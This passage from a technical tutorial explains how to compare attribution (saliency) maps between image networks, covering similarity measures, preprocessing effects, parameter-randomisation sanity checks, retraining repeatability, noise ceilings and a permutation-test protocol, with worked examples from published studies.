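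$$\cos(p, q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1, for maps that are negative multiples of each other, to 1, for maps that are positive multiples. It depends on the signs of the scores but not on the overall scale of each map.

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean, so it also doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores in a map. This can discard information, because a score of zero usually means a pixel contributes nothing.

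Spearman rank correlation replaces each pixel's score with its rank within its map, then computes the Pearson correlation between the two maps' ranks. It ignores how far apart the scores are. All pixels count equally, so the order of thousands of background pixels with tiny scores can outweigh the order of the few pixels with large ones.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows at the same position in both maps and averages the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, give the formula for one window as

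$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_p\mu_q + C_1}{\mu_p^2 + \mu_q^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{pq} + C_2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + C_2}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{pq}$ the covariance. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ are usually small. SSIM depends on scale, unlike the other measures here. It is also the only one that takes account of which pixels are neighbours. The others treat a map as a list, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would not change their values.

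The last measure, intersection over union (IoU), compares the highest-scoring pixels in each map, such as the top 10%. It is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It ignores lower scores and the ranking of pixels within each set.

Two maps of a five-pixel image, $p = (10, 3, 2, 1, 0)$ and $q = (10, 0, 1, 2, 3)$, show how much the measures' scores can differ. The SSIM values are computed with the whole image as one window and without the constants.

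| Measure | $p$ and $q$ | After doubling $q$ | After reversing the signs of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.91 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SSIM | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| IoU of the top pixel | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both maps rank the same pixel highest but rank the other four in opposite orders. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the agreement on the top pixel, while Spearman correlation gives equal weight to the disagreement on the others. SSIM does not change when $q$ is negated, because the mean and the covariance both change sign and the changes cancel.

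### The same two networks, four answers

With only two input features, Pearson correlation is always 1, −1 or undefined, so cosine similarity is more informative for networks A and B. These are the cosine similarities at (2, 1).

| Method | Map for A | Map for B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | 0.71 |
| Occlusion with zeros | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | 0.45 |
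| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 1.00 |

The networks and the input are the same in every row. With the mean baseline (1, 1), B's map is all zeros, so the similarity is undefined. Interpreting a similarity score therefore requires knowing the attribution method and the baseline, and a score of 0.95 from one study cannot be compared with 0.45 from another that used a different method.

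### How preprocessing moves the score

Researchers often process maps before displaying them, and a score computed on the processed maps can be very different.

Taking the absolute values of two maps before comparing them removes differences in sign. For example, the networks $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ have the gradient-times-input maps (2, 1) and (2, −1) at the input (2, 1). These maps have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but their absolute values are identical. Taking absolute values also makes unrelated maps look alike. Two large maps of independent, normally distributed noise have a cosine similarity near 0, which rises to about $2/\pi$, or 0.64, after taking absolute values.

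**Clipping.** Capping the scores of $p$ and $q$ at 3 lowers their cosine similarity from 0.91 to 0.57 and their Pearson correlation from 0.84 to −0.47, because most of their similarity came from one very high score. Grad-CAM's final relu is also a form of clipping.

**Rescaling.** Dividing a map by its largest absolute value affects SSIM and the average squared difference between maps, but not cosine similarity or the correlations. Binder and colleagues object that the largest value is unstable, because one extreme pixel can shrink all the other scores. They instead divide each map by the square root of its average squared score. The average squared difference between two such maps equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

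**Smoothing.** The maps (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours raises the similarity to 0.67. Smoothing is reasonable if a shift of one pixel doesn't matter, but it makes the score depend partly on the amount of smoothing.

Comparing two maps at the coarser of their resolutions avoids penalising a network for having a more detailed map. Suppose one network's map has a score of 1 on one pixel in a two-by-two block and 0 on the other three, while another network's map has a single positive score for the whole block. Enlarging the coarse map gives all four pixels the same score, and the cosine similarity is 0.5. Averaging the finer map over the block instead gives a similarity of 1.

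Enlarging maps also makes chance agreement look more significant than it is. The correlation between two unrelated maps of $n$ independent values typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.14 for a 7 by 7 grid and 0.004 for 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging a 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 adds no independent values, so 0.14 still applies.

### What unrelated maps score

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so maps of different photographs often have high scores in the same place. Suppose a network's map is (0, 3, 4, 1, 0) for a bird facing left and (0, 1, 4, 3, 0) for one facing right. The two maps have a Pearson correlation of 0.70 and a cosine similarity of 0.85, although they explain different images. All of this similarity comes from the central peak they share, since subtracting their average, (0, 2, 4, 2, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 1, 0), which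 have a correlation of −1.

A simple control is to compare the first network's map of one image with the second network's map of a different image. If maps of the same image score 0.75 and maps of different images score 0.70, the two networks' maps share little information about individual images.

Random maps are an easier control but usually too lenient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and four similarity measures all averaged within 0.002 of zero. Real maps are often smooth and centred, so a score well above zero does not show that two networks use the same evidence. Smoothing the noise to match the real maps gives a fairer control.

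Random maps overlap by chance even without smoothing. If each map's top set contains a fraction $t$ of the pixels, the expected IoU is about $t/(2-t)$, which is 0.05 for the top 10% and 0.33 for the top half.

Mismatched images do not reveal similarity that comes from the input itself, such as the zeros that black pixels receive in both networks' maps with a black baseline. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, show that these shared zeros can dominate Spearman correlation when researchers use absolute values. If a fraction $z$ of the pixels are zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the correlation for a large map is about

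$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

If two maps of absolute attributions are zero at the same pixels and independent elsewhere, their expected Spearman correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, roughly the share of black pixels in an MNIST digit. Leaving out the shared zeros removes this effect. Controlling for the input's other effects on the score requires a map of the same image from an untrained network.

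### The parameter randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues used such networks to test attribution methods. If a method's map depends on what a network has learned, destroying the learned weights should change the map. Their main test has four steps:

1. Compute a map on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random ones and compute the map again for the same image and class.
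3. Score how similar the new map is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.

They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact. The networks were an Inception v3 for ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks for MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They measured similarity with Spearman correlation (with and without absolute values), SSIM and a comparison of edge directions.

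Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets its negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by a Grad-CAM map.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed, although SSIM stayed high on Inception v3 | Passed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signed rank correlation fell to zero, but the maps still looked similar | Mixed |
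| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Almost none | Failed |

A similarity score can differ greatly from a visual impression. For a photograph of a bird, the signed rank correlation of integrated gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird's outline remained visible after several more stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input, so the image shows through even when the gradients are random.

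In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they memorised over 95% of the training set. The results were similar. Integrated gradients maps from these networks changed sign in many places but still showed the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

A failed test is a serious warning when comparing two networks, because a method that gives a trained network and a random one nearly the same map may do the same for any two networks.

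### Objections and replies

Before the full paper appeared, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) claimed in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that random networks produce maps visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped develop integrated gradients, replied that the numerical similarity came from taking absolute values and counting the shared zeros.

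They repeated the test on 50 MNIST images. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero. When they took absolute values and excluded the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying each image by two different random vectors gave two maps with almost the same correlation, 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image. The sum of the scores also fell towards zero as the network became unable to recognise the digit. Rank correlation cannot detect this, because it ignores scale.

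*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addressed these concerns by reporting the rank correlation both with and without absolute values. It confirmed that the signed correlation disappears, but maintained that people cannot tell the maps apart by eye. Sundararajan and Taly take a similar view on this point, agreeing that visualisation needs more work.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test images confound the result. When an image contains a single centred object, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so similar maps could both be right. They made images by pairing photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to label only the photograph from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the fine-tuned network and both photographs for a random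 one.

This shows that guided backpropagation maps can depend on the network's weights. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, also concludes that a failed test applies to a particular combination of method, network and task. But Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps, and most comparisons use ordinary photographs with one main object. On those images, guided backpropagation could still produce similar maps for different networks.

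Binder and colleagues raise two further problems, the first of which is that the randomisation test favours noisy maps. If two maps' scores are unrelated, the covariance in the SSIM formula is zero and the SSIM score is close to its minimum. Spearman correlation behaves the same way. A method that returned pure noise would therefore do extremely well on the test, and plain gradients, which resemble noise in deep ReLU networks, have an unfair advantage. In an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed the gradient methods, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

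The second problem is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. If the activations in one group are ten times larger than those in another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to the next unit, according to Binder and colleagues' formula. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry information around the randomised weights. Randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 hardly changed its class scores, so an accurate map should hardly have changed either.

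Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether random weights affect a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version randomises from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. This raised the SSIM of gradient methods considerably and barely affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise explains only a small part of the gap.

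The other version randomises the whole network and calculates how much the entropy of the map's scores rises, instead of measuring similarity. It relies on the assumption that a random network should produce a less orderly map. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, but in some settings it also ranked random maps above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Every method's maps changed to some extent under randomisation, so all the methods passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

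Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer and found more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. The paper interprets the low similarity as a sign that the map shows what the model responds to. Binder and colleagues' point about noise weakens that inference.

### A low anchor for the similarity scale

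These objections mostly concern ranking attribution methods. A comparison of two networks can instead use randomisation with a single method to find out how similar the maps would be if the networks shared no learned features.

To obtain this low anchor, researchers can compare each trained network's map with the map of a fully randomised copy of the other network, then average over images and several random draws. All the layers should be random, since randomising only the top ones leaves learned features in place. The image, class, baseline and preprocessing should match those of the main comparison. The high anchor is the agreement between copies of a network trained from different random seeds. If $s$ is the score for the two networks, $s_0$ the low anchor and $s_1$ the high one, the rescaled score is

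$$\frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

Suppose two networks score 0.60. With anchors of 0.42 and 0.75, the rescaled score is 0.55, about halfway between them. With anchors of 0.10 and 0.62, it is 0.96, so the networks agree almost as well as retrained copies do. If the anchors are close together, the method cannot distinguish learned features from the effects of the image and architecture, and researchers should choose a different one.

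### Teacher and student networks

Distillation, which trains a small student network to imitate the class probabilities of a larger teacher, is a natural place to apply these scores.

Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied a ResNet-50 teacher and MobileNetV3 students with a tenth as many parameters. They trained the students on 50 ImageNet classes, with different weights on imitating the teacher and on matching the correct labels, and five students for each weighting. The teacher's accuracy was 81.45%, and the students' averages ranged from 80.46% to 84.43%.

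Maps were made with Grad-CAM and three of its variants, and each network's maps were scored separately. Two measures tested whether deleting high-scoring pixels lowered the network's performance, and two tested whether the high-scoring pixels fell inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. The teacher network scored better than the student networks on three of the four measures. Among the students, those trained on labels alone generally scored best, and those trained on a mixture of labels and imitation of the teacher often scored worst.

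Wilfling and colleagues conclude that distillation may reduce the quality of maps, although they tested only one pair of architectures. Missingness bias may also affect the deletion results. The students trained on images with black rectangles, while the teacher was pretrained, so missing pixels may affect some of the networks more than others.

The study does not measure whether a student's maps resemble the teacher's. Two maps can place the same share of their scores inside a bird's outline even if one places them on the head and the other on the tail. Wilfling and colleagues cite an earlier study of chest X-rays that compared teacher and student maps directly, but only by eye, and found the students' maps more compact.

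A better test could use the same teacher and student networks and score, for each image, how similar the teacher's map is to each student's map for the same class. The students trained only on labels provide a baseline, because any similarity between their maps and the teacher's arises without distillation. Only a higher score for the distilled students would suggest that training on the teacher's probabilities also leads a student to rely on the same parts of the image as the teacher.

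## Whether the maps repeat when a network is retrained

Training the same architecture twice on the same data usually gives two networks with similar accuracy but different weights, and their attribution maps may differ too. The maps of two ResNets trained this way might therefore differ at least as much as those of a ResNet and a transformer, in which case architecture would be a poor explanation for the difference between the ResNet and the transformer.

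Networks A and B have the same architecture, in which two weighted relu units are added together. If a training set contained only inputs where $x_2$ is half of $x_1$, both networks would fit it equally well, so one training run could produce A and another B. At (2, 1), their integrated gradients maps with a (0, 0) baseline have a cosine similarity of only 0.45. A similarity of 0.45 between A and a network with a different architecture would therefore not show that the architecture affects the maps.

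Repeatability is the agreement between maps from separately trained networks of the same architecture, and reproducibility is the agreement between maps from different architectures. A claim that an architecture changes which input features a network relies on requires reproducibility to be clearly lower than repeatability. A claim about two particular trained networks doesn't require this, because if one depends on a copyright tag and the other doesn't, that remains true however a third network would behave. However, the difference between the two doesn't show what caused it.

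### Randomness in training and in the attribution method

In training, the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and many networks also use dropout, which switches off random units. Some attribution methods add their own randomness, such as LIME's random masks and SmoothGrad's noise. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline give the same map every time for the same network and input, so any variation in their maps between training runs comes from the networks.

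If an attribution method is itself random, researchers can separate the variation it causes from the variation caused by retraining by explaining one network several times and then explaining several retrained networks. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, did this with networks that predict whether students will pass an online course. The input features were weekly measures of activity, such as time spent watching videos. Swamy used the Contrastive Explanation Method, which looks for small changes to the input that would change the prediction and scores the input features involved.

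For each of four courses, Swamy trained five networks that differed only in their random seed and explained their predictions for 100 students. She then explained the most accurate network's predictions with five different seeds for the attribution method. The scores varied widely between networks but much less between repeated explanations of one network, and for two of the courses the repeated explanations hardly varied at all. In another course, video time in week 10 scored 0.34 for one network and 0 for another, even though all five networks were about equally accurate.

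This evidence covers one method on tables of student activity, and the balance could differ for images. For example, LIME with few random masks could vary a lot even for a single network. Studies that use such a method need to measure how much the maps vary between runs on the same network as well as between retrained networks.

Swamy also reports that adversarial training made the scores more consistent between networks without lowering accuracy. Fewer input features scored as important in the adversarially trained networks. This may explain part of the improvement, since an input feature that scores zero in every run adds no variation.

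### Chest X-rays and structural similarity

An early study of both kinds of agreement used chest X-rays. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained convolutional networks to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in one dataset and pneumonia in another. They measured repeatability between two InceptionV3 networks and reproducibility between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. They scored similarity with SSIM, which compares small windows of two maps, and treated 0.5 as the minimum acceptable score.

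The table gives exact values for the best and worst methods, and for the others it shows only whether they reached 0.5. XRAI, the best method, adds up integrated gradients scores over regions of the image.

| Method | Pneumothorax, repeatability | Pneumothorax, reproducibility | Pneumonia, repeatability | Pneumonia, reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
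| Grad-CAM | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Plain gradient | Below 0.5 | 0.169 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.176 | Below 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.184 |

For pneumonia, repeatability was higher than reproducibility with every method. For pneumothorax, repeatability was lower with SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients, meaning that the maps from two InceptionV3 networks were less similar than those from an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121.

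In the same study, XRAI's maps stayed too similar to the originals after Arun and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random ones. Much of XRAI's high repeatability may therefore come from the image, since the method divides the image into regions before scoring them. High repeatability is useful evidence about learned features only if it is well above the similarity between maps from trained and random networks.

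Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with the outputs of networks trained to locate the disease. Two such networks agreed with each other with an SSIM of 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia. These scores are hard for attribution maps to match, because the locating networks learned from outlines or boxes that showed where the disease was, whereas a classifier's training doesn't specify which pixels to use.

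The ranking of methods also depended on the similarity score. In a shorter paper on the pneumonia images, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), the same group used Spearman correlation. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across architectures, ahead of XRAI's.

A larger problem is that the longer paper uses only two InceptionV3s and one DenseNet-121, so each of its repeatability figures comes from a single pair of networks. Testing hundreds of X-rays gives a precise figure for that pair but does not show how much the figure would differ for another pair.

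### Consistency as separability

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured repeatability by how easily a simple classifier could tell two networks' maps apart. They trained a logistic regression to decide which of two networks, $a$ or $b$, had produced a map. If $M_{(a,b)}$ is its accuracy and $\alpha$ is the number of pairs compared, the consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\left|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\right|$$

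The consistency is 1 when the classifier can only guess, with an accuracy of 0.5, and 0 when it is always right. An accuracy of 0.975, typical of the listed pairs of digit networks, gives a consistency of 0.05.

The models classified MNIST digits or detected edema (a build-up of fluid) in chest X-rays. Between runs, Watson and colleagues changed only the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. They made most of the maps with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

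| Model | Data | Accuracy | Consistency, SHAP | Consistency, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 | Not reported |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99.1% | 0.22 | Not reported |
| Fully connected network | Digits | 98.1% | 0.07 | Not reported |
| Network with two convolutional layers | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0 | Not reported |
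| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 | Not reported |

The support vector machine was the only kernel method tested. Kernel methods classify an input by its similarity to training examples. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so different runs should reach essentially the same solution. The support vector machine's high consistency is therefore expected, and does not show that it relies on better evidence than the neural networks do.

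Consistency can also be low when two networks' maps look almost identical. Suppose one network's maps always match the other's except for a slightly higher score on one pixel. A classifier could use that pixel to identify the network every time, so the consistency would be 0.

The measure can also miss complete disagreement, because it ignores which image each map belongs to. Suppose one network has the map (1, 0) for a first image and (0, 1) for a second, and another network has these maps swapped. The two collections of maps are the same, so the classifier can only guess and the consistency is 1, even though the networks disagree on both images. A similarity score computed image by image avoids both problems.

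### Signal and noise across thirty networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained enough copies to separate the part of a map that repeats from the part that doesn't. For each image, they computed the average map over all the copies, $\mu$, and the standard deviation of each pixel's score, $\sigma$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

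$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where the bars denote the length of the list of pixel values. They trained 30 ResNet-18s on Imagenette, all with validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For gradient maps of the logits, the ratio averaged 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. In two gradient maps of the same golf ball, the highlighted areas barely overlapped.

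If the noise in different copies is independent, the expected cosine similarity between two copies' maps is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

A ratio of 0.59 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.26. Two architectures whose gradient maps have a similarity of 0.26 might therefore differ no more than two separately trained copies of this ResNet-18.

Woerl and colleagues also retrained the network from the same starting weights each time, so that only the training process itself was random. The ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so the starting weights caused only part of the variation between maps. The increase may even overstate their role, because anything that the shared starting weights contribute to every map counts as signal. Fixing the starting weights would therefore be a poor way to make two architectures comparable, because it would hide some of the variation that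 the comparison is meant to measure.

A slower, more conventional training schedule gave a ratio of 0.79, which makes it unlikely that fast training caused the noise. Wider networks tended to have less noise and deeper ones more. Maps from more elaborate attribution methods (SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM) also varied between copies, some more than plain gradient maps, although Grad-CAM at the top layer was less affected. SmoothGrad averages over noisy inputs, which cannot cancel differences between networks.

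Averaging the maps of $n$ retrained copies of a network shrinks the noise in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and Woerl and colleagues recommend using tens of networks. But the average map describes what an architecture tends to learn from the data, and may not describe any single network.

### Six architectures with ten runs each

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured agreement within and between six image networks. They trained networks to predict the average rating of how authentic an image looked, using 1,367 AI-generated images rated by 25 people.

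Each network had a backbone, which turns an image into a list of learned features, and a small readout, which turns those features into a rating. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the already trained backbones frozen and trained the readout ten times for each one, with different starting weights and different splits of the images into training and validation sets. They compared the maps for 138 test images, using Pearson correlation and the overlap (IoU) of the highest-scoring 5% of the image.

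| Backbone | Correlation of predictions with human ratings | Grad-CAM, correlation | Grad-CAM, IoU | LIME, correlation | LIME, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
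| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

Barlow Twins is a ResNet trained without labels to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. The other five learned from labelled images.

The maps mostly repeated well, but similar predictions did not guarantee similar maps. Predictions from separate runs correlated at 0.90 for DenseNet-161 and 0.91 for ResNet-152, but DenseNet-161's Grad-CAM maps were much less repeatable than ResNet-152's. Their repeatability also varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.20. For Barlow Twins and EfficientNet-B3, images that people rated as more authentic tended to have more repeatable maps. Repeatability had no clear relationship with how accurately the networks predicted an image's rating.

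To compare architectures, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each backbone's ten maps for an image and correlated the averages. With Grad-CAM, agreement was low to moderate. Maps from the four non-VGG backbones tended to correlate positively with one another, while the two VGGs' maps differed from theirs. With LIME, agreement was low overall and highest between the VGGs.

The VGGs may differ from the other networks because they relied on image quality to predict authenticity. People's ratings of authenticity and quality correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict one by responding to the other. After Re Depaolini and Hasson statistically removed the effect of quality, the VGGs' predictions barely correlated with the authenticity ratings (0.01 and 0.03), while the other networks' predictions still correlated with them at 0.15 to 0.24.

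The third attribution method was pixel masking, which covers squares of three sizes around each pixel and averages the change in the prediction. Agreement between architectures was near zero on average, although the VGGs had a correlation of 0.35. Masking was so slow that Re Depaolini and Hasson used only one run per architecture and did not measure whether the maps repeat across runs. The architectures may therefore rely on different parts of the image, or masking maps may vary just as much between runs of one architecture.

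The frozen backbones limit what the high repeatability shows. For Grad-CAM, all ten runs started from the same channels. The runs could differ only in the channels' weights and in which channels remained after pruning removed unhelpful ones. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that they measured the stability of the readout, not of the whole network. Retraining the backbones would probably lower the correlations.

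The same limitation affects the comparison between architectures. The study used only one backbone per architecture, so the backbones differed in design and in the chance outcome of their original training. Two ResNet-152 backbones trained from different seeds might also have had weakly correlated maps. These six backbones led to different maps, but the study cannot show how much of the difference comes from architecture.

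### The noise ceiling

If a network's maps vary between training runs, they cannot be expected to match another network's maps perfectly, even if both architectures learn the same things on average. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation to expect given this variation.

Suppose each map is the sum of a stable part, which is the same in every run, and an independent run-specific part. The average correlation between two runs of network A, written $r_A$, is then the share of the variance that comes from the stable part. This share is A's reliability. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the stable parts of A's and B's maps, the expected correlation between one run of each network is about

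$$r_{AB} = \rho\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

Since $\rho$ cannot exceed 1, the ceiling is $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. Re Depaolini and Hasson apply this formula to human ratings and network predictions, and the same reasoning works for maps. DenseNet-161 and EfficientNet-B3 had Grad-CAM reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.85, which give a ceiling of

$$\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.85} \approx 0.81$$

If single maps from these two networks correlated at 0.81, there would be no evidence that their stable parts differed. A correlation of 0.40 would imply a correlation of about $0.40/0.81 = 0.49$ between the stable parts.

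Averaging the maps of several runs raises the ceiling. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $n$ runs as

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With ten runs, the reliabilities rise from 0.78 to 0.973 and from 0.85 to 0.983, which raises the ceiling to about 0.98. The last column of the table shows two networks with a reliability of 0.26, the value implied by the ResNet-18 gradient maps.

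| Runs averaged per network | Ceiling with reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.85 | Ceiling with reliabilities of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

This calculation strengthens the evidence that Grad-CAM maps agree only weakly between architectures. Those correlations came from averages of ten runs, so variation between readouts can explain very little of the disagreement. The reliabilities for pixel masking are unknown, so the ceiling is also unknown.

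The formula applies to correlations, not to SSIM or IoU. Reliability can also differ greatly between images, as it did for DenseNet-161, so it is better to estimate a ceiling for each image than to use one average. The reliability estimate has to include every source of randomness that separates the networks. Measuring it with frozen backbones would set the ceiling too high for a comparison of architectures in general.

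### A protocol for comparing two networks

A comparison that takes retraining into account can follow these steps:

1. Train several copies of each network from different starting weights and with different data orders, and check that their accuracies are similar. If the claim should hold for other samples of training data, vary the training sample as well.
2. Compute maps for the same images with the same explained quantity, method, baseline and preprocessing. If the method is random, repeat it for each copy and average the results.
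3. For every pair of copies, compute the similarity of their maps for each image and average over the images.
4. Average these similarities over the pairs within network A, the pairs within network B and the pairs that contain one copy of each.
5. Subtract the between-group average from the mean of the two within-group averages. A gap near zero means that switching networks changes the maps no more than retraining does.
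6. Use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the gap.

For example, suppose the average correlation is 0.80 within A, 0.70 within B and 0.45 between them. The gap is 0.30. The noise ceiling is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.70} = 0.75$, and dividing 0.45 by it gives an estimated correlation of 0.60 between the stable parts. If the between-group average were 0.74 instead, the estimate would be 0.99, and noise would account for almost all of the difference between A and B.

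The permutation test assumes that the labels "A" and "B" make no difference to the maps. It reassigns these labels among the trained copies in every way that keeps the group sizes the same, and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, with a gap at least as large as the real gap.

The test must shuffle whole training runs, not individual images. All the maps from one trained copy share that copy's peculiarities, so comparing two networks on 1,000 images does not give 1,000 independent comparisons of their architectures. The number of runs also limits how small the p-value can be. Swapping the two labels on every run leaves the gap unchanged, so $n$ copies of each network give $\binom{2n}{n}/2$ distinct assignments.

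| Copies of each network | Distinct assignments | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

A p-value below 0.05 therefore requires at least four copies of each network. A small p-value shows only that the two groups differ, so the size of the gap and the estimated correlation between the stable parts still matter.

It also helps to compare maps of different images from the same network. If two trained copies' maps of one image differ as much as one copy's maps of two different images, the maps contain little repeatable information about the individual image. Martins (2021), in *Interpretability of deep neural networks at the model level*, made this comparison in experiments with up to 200 trained copies of a network that classified cartoon faces.

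Training several copies of a large network is often too expensive. Researchers with only one copy of each network can still report how the two differ, but they should not attribute the difference to the architecture or training method.

### Noisy maps or different learned features

Maps may repeat poorly when a network is retrained either because the attribution method exaggerates unimportant differences between the networks or because the networks learned to rely on different features.

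Watson and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found that consistency correlated only weakly with two measures of explanation quality (0.4 and −0.3), and argued that if the explanations are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the networks. They also used SVCCA to compare digit networks trained from different seeds, and found similar final layers but very different convolutional layers. However, their argument assumes that the explanations are faithful, which the weak correlations do not establish. Networks with different internal layers can also compute the same output, as B and its variant do on non-negative inputs.

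Even a method without randomness can exaggerate small differences between networks. Guided IG, for example, produced opposite maps for P and Q, which differ only slightly from B and from each other. If P and Q were two training runs, these maps would suggest that the runs had learned to rely on different inputs.

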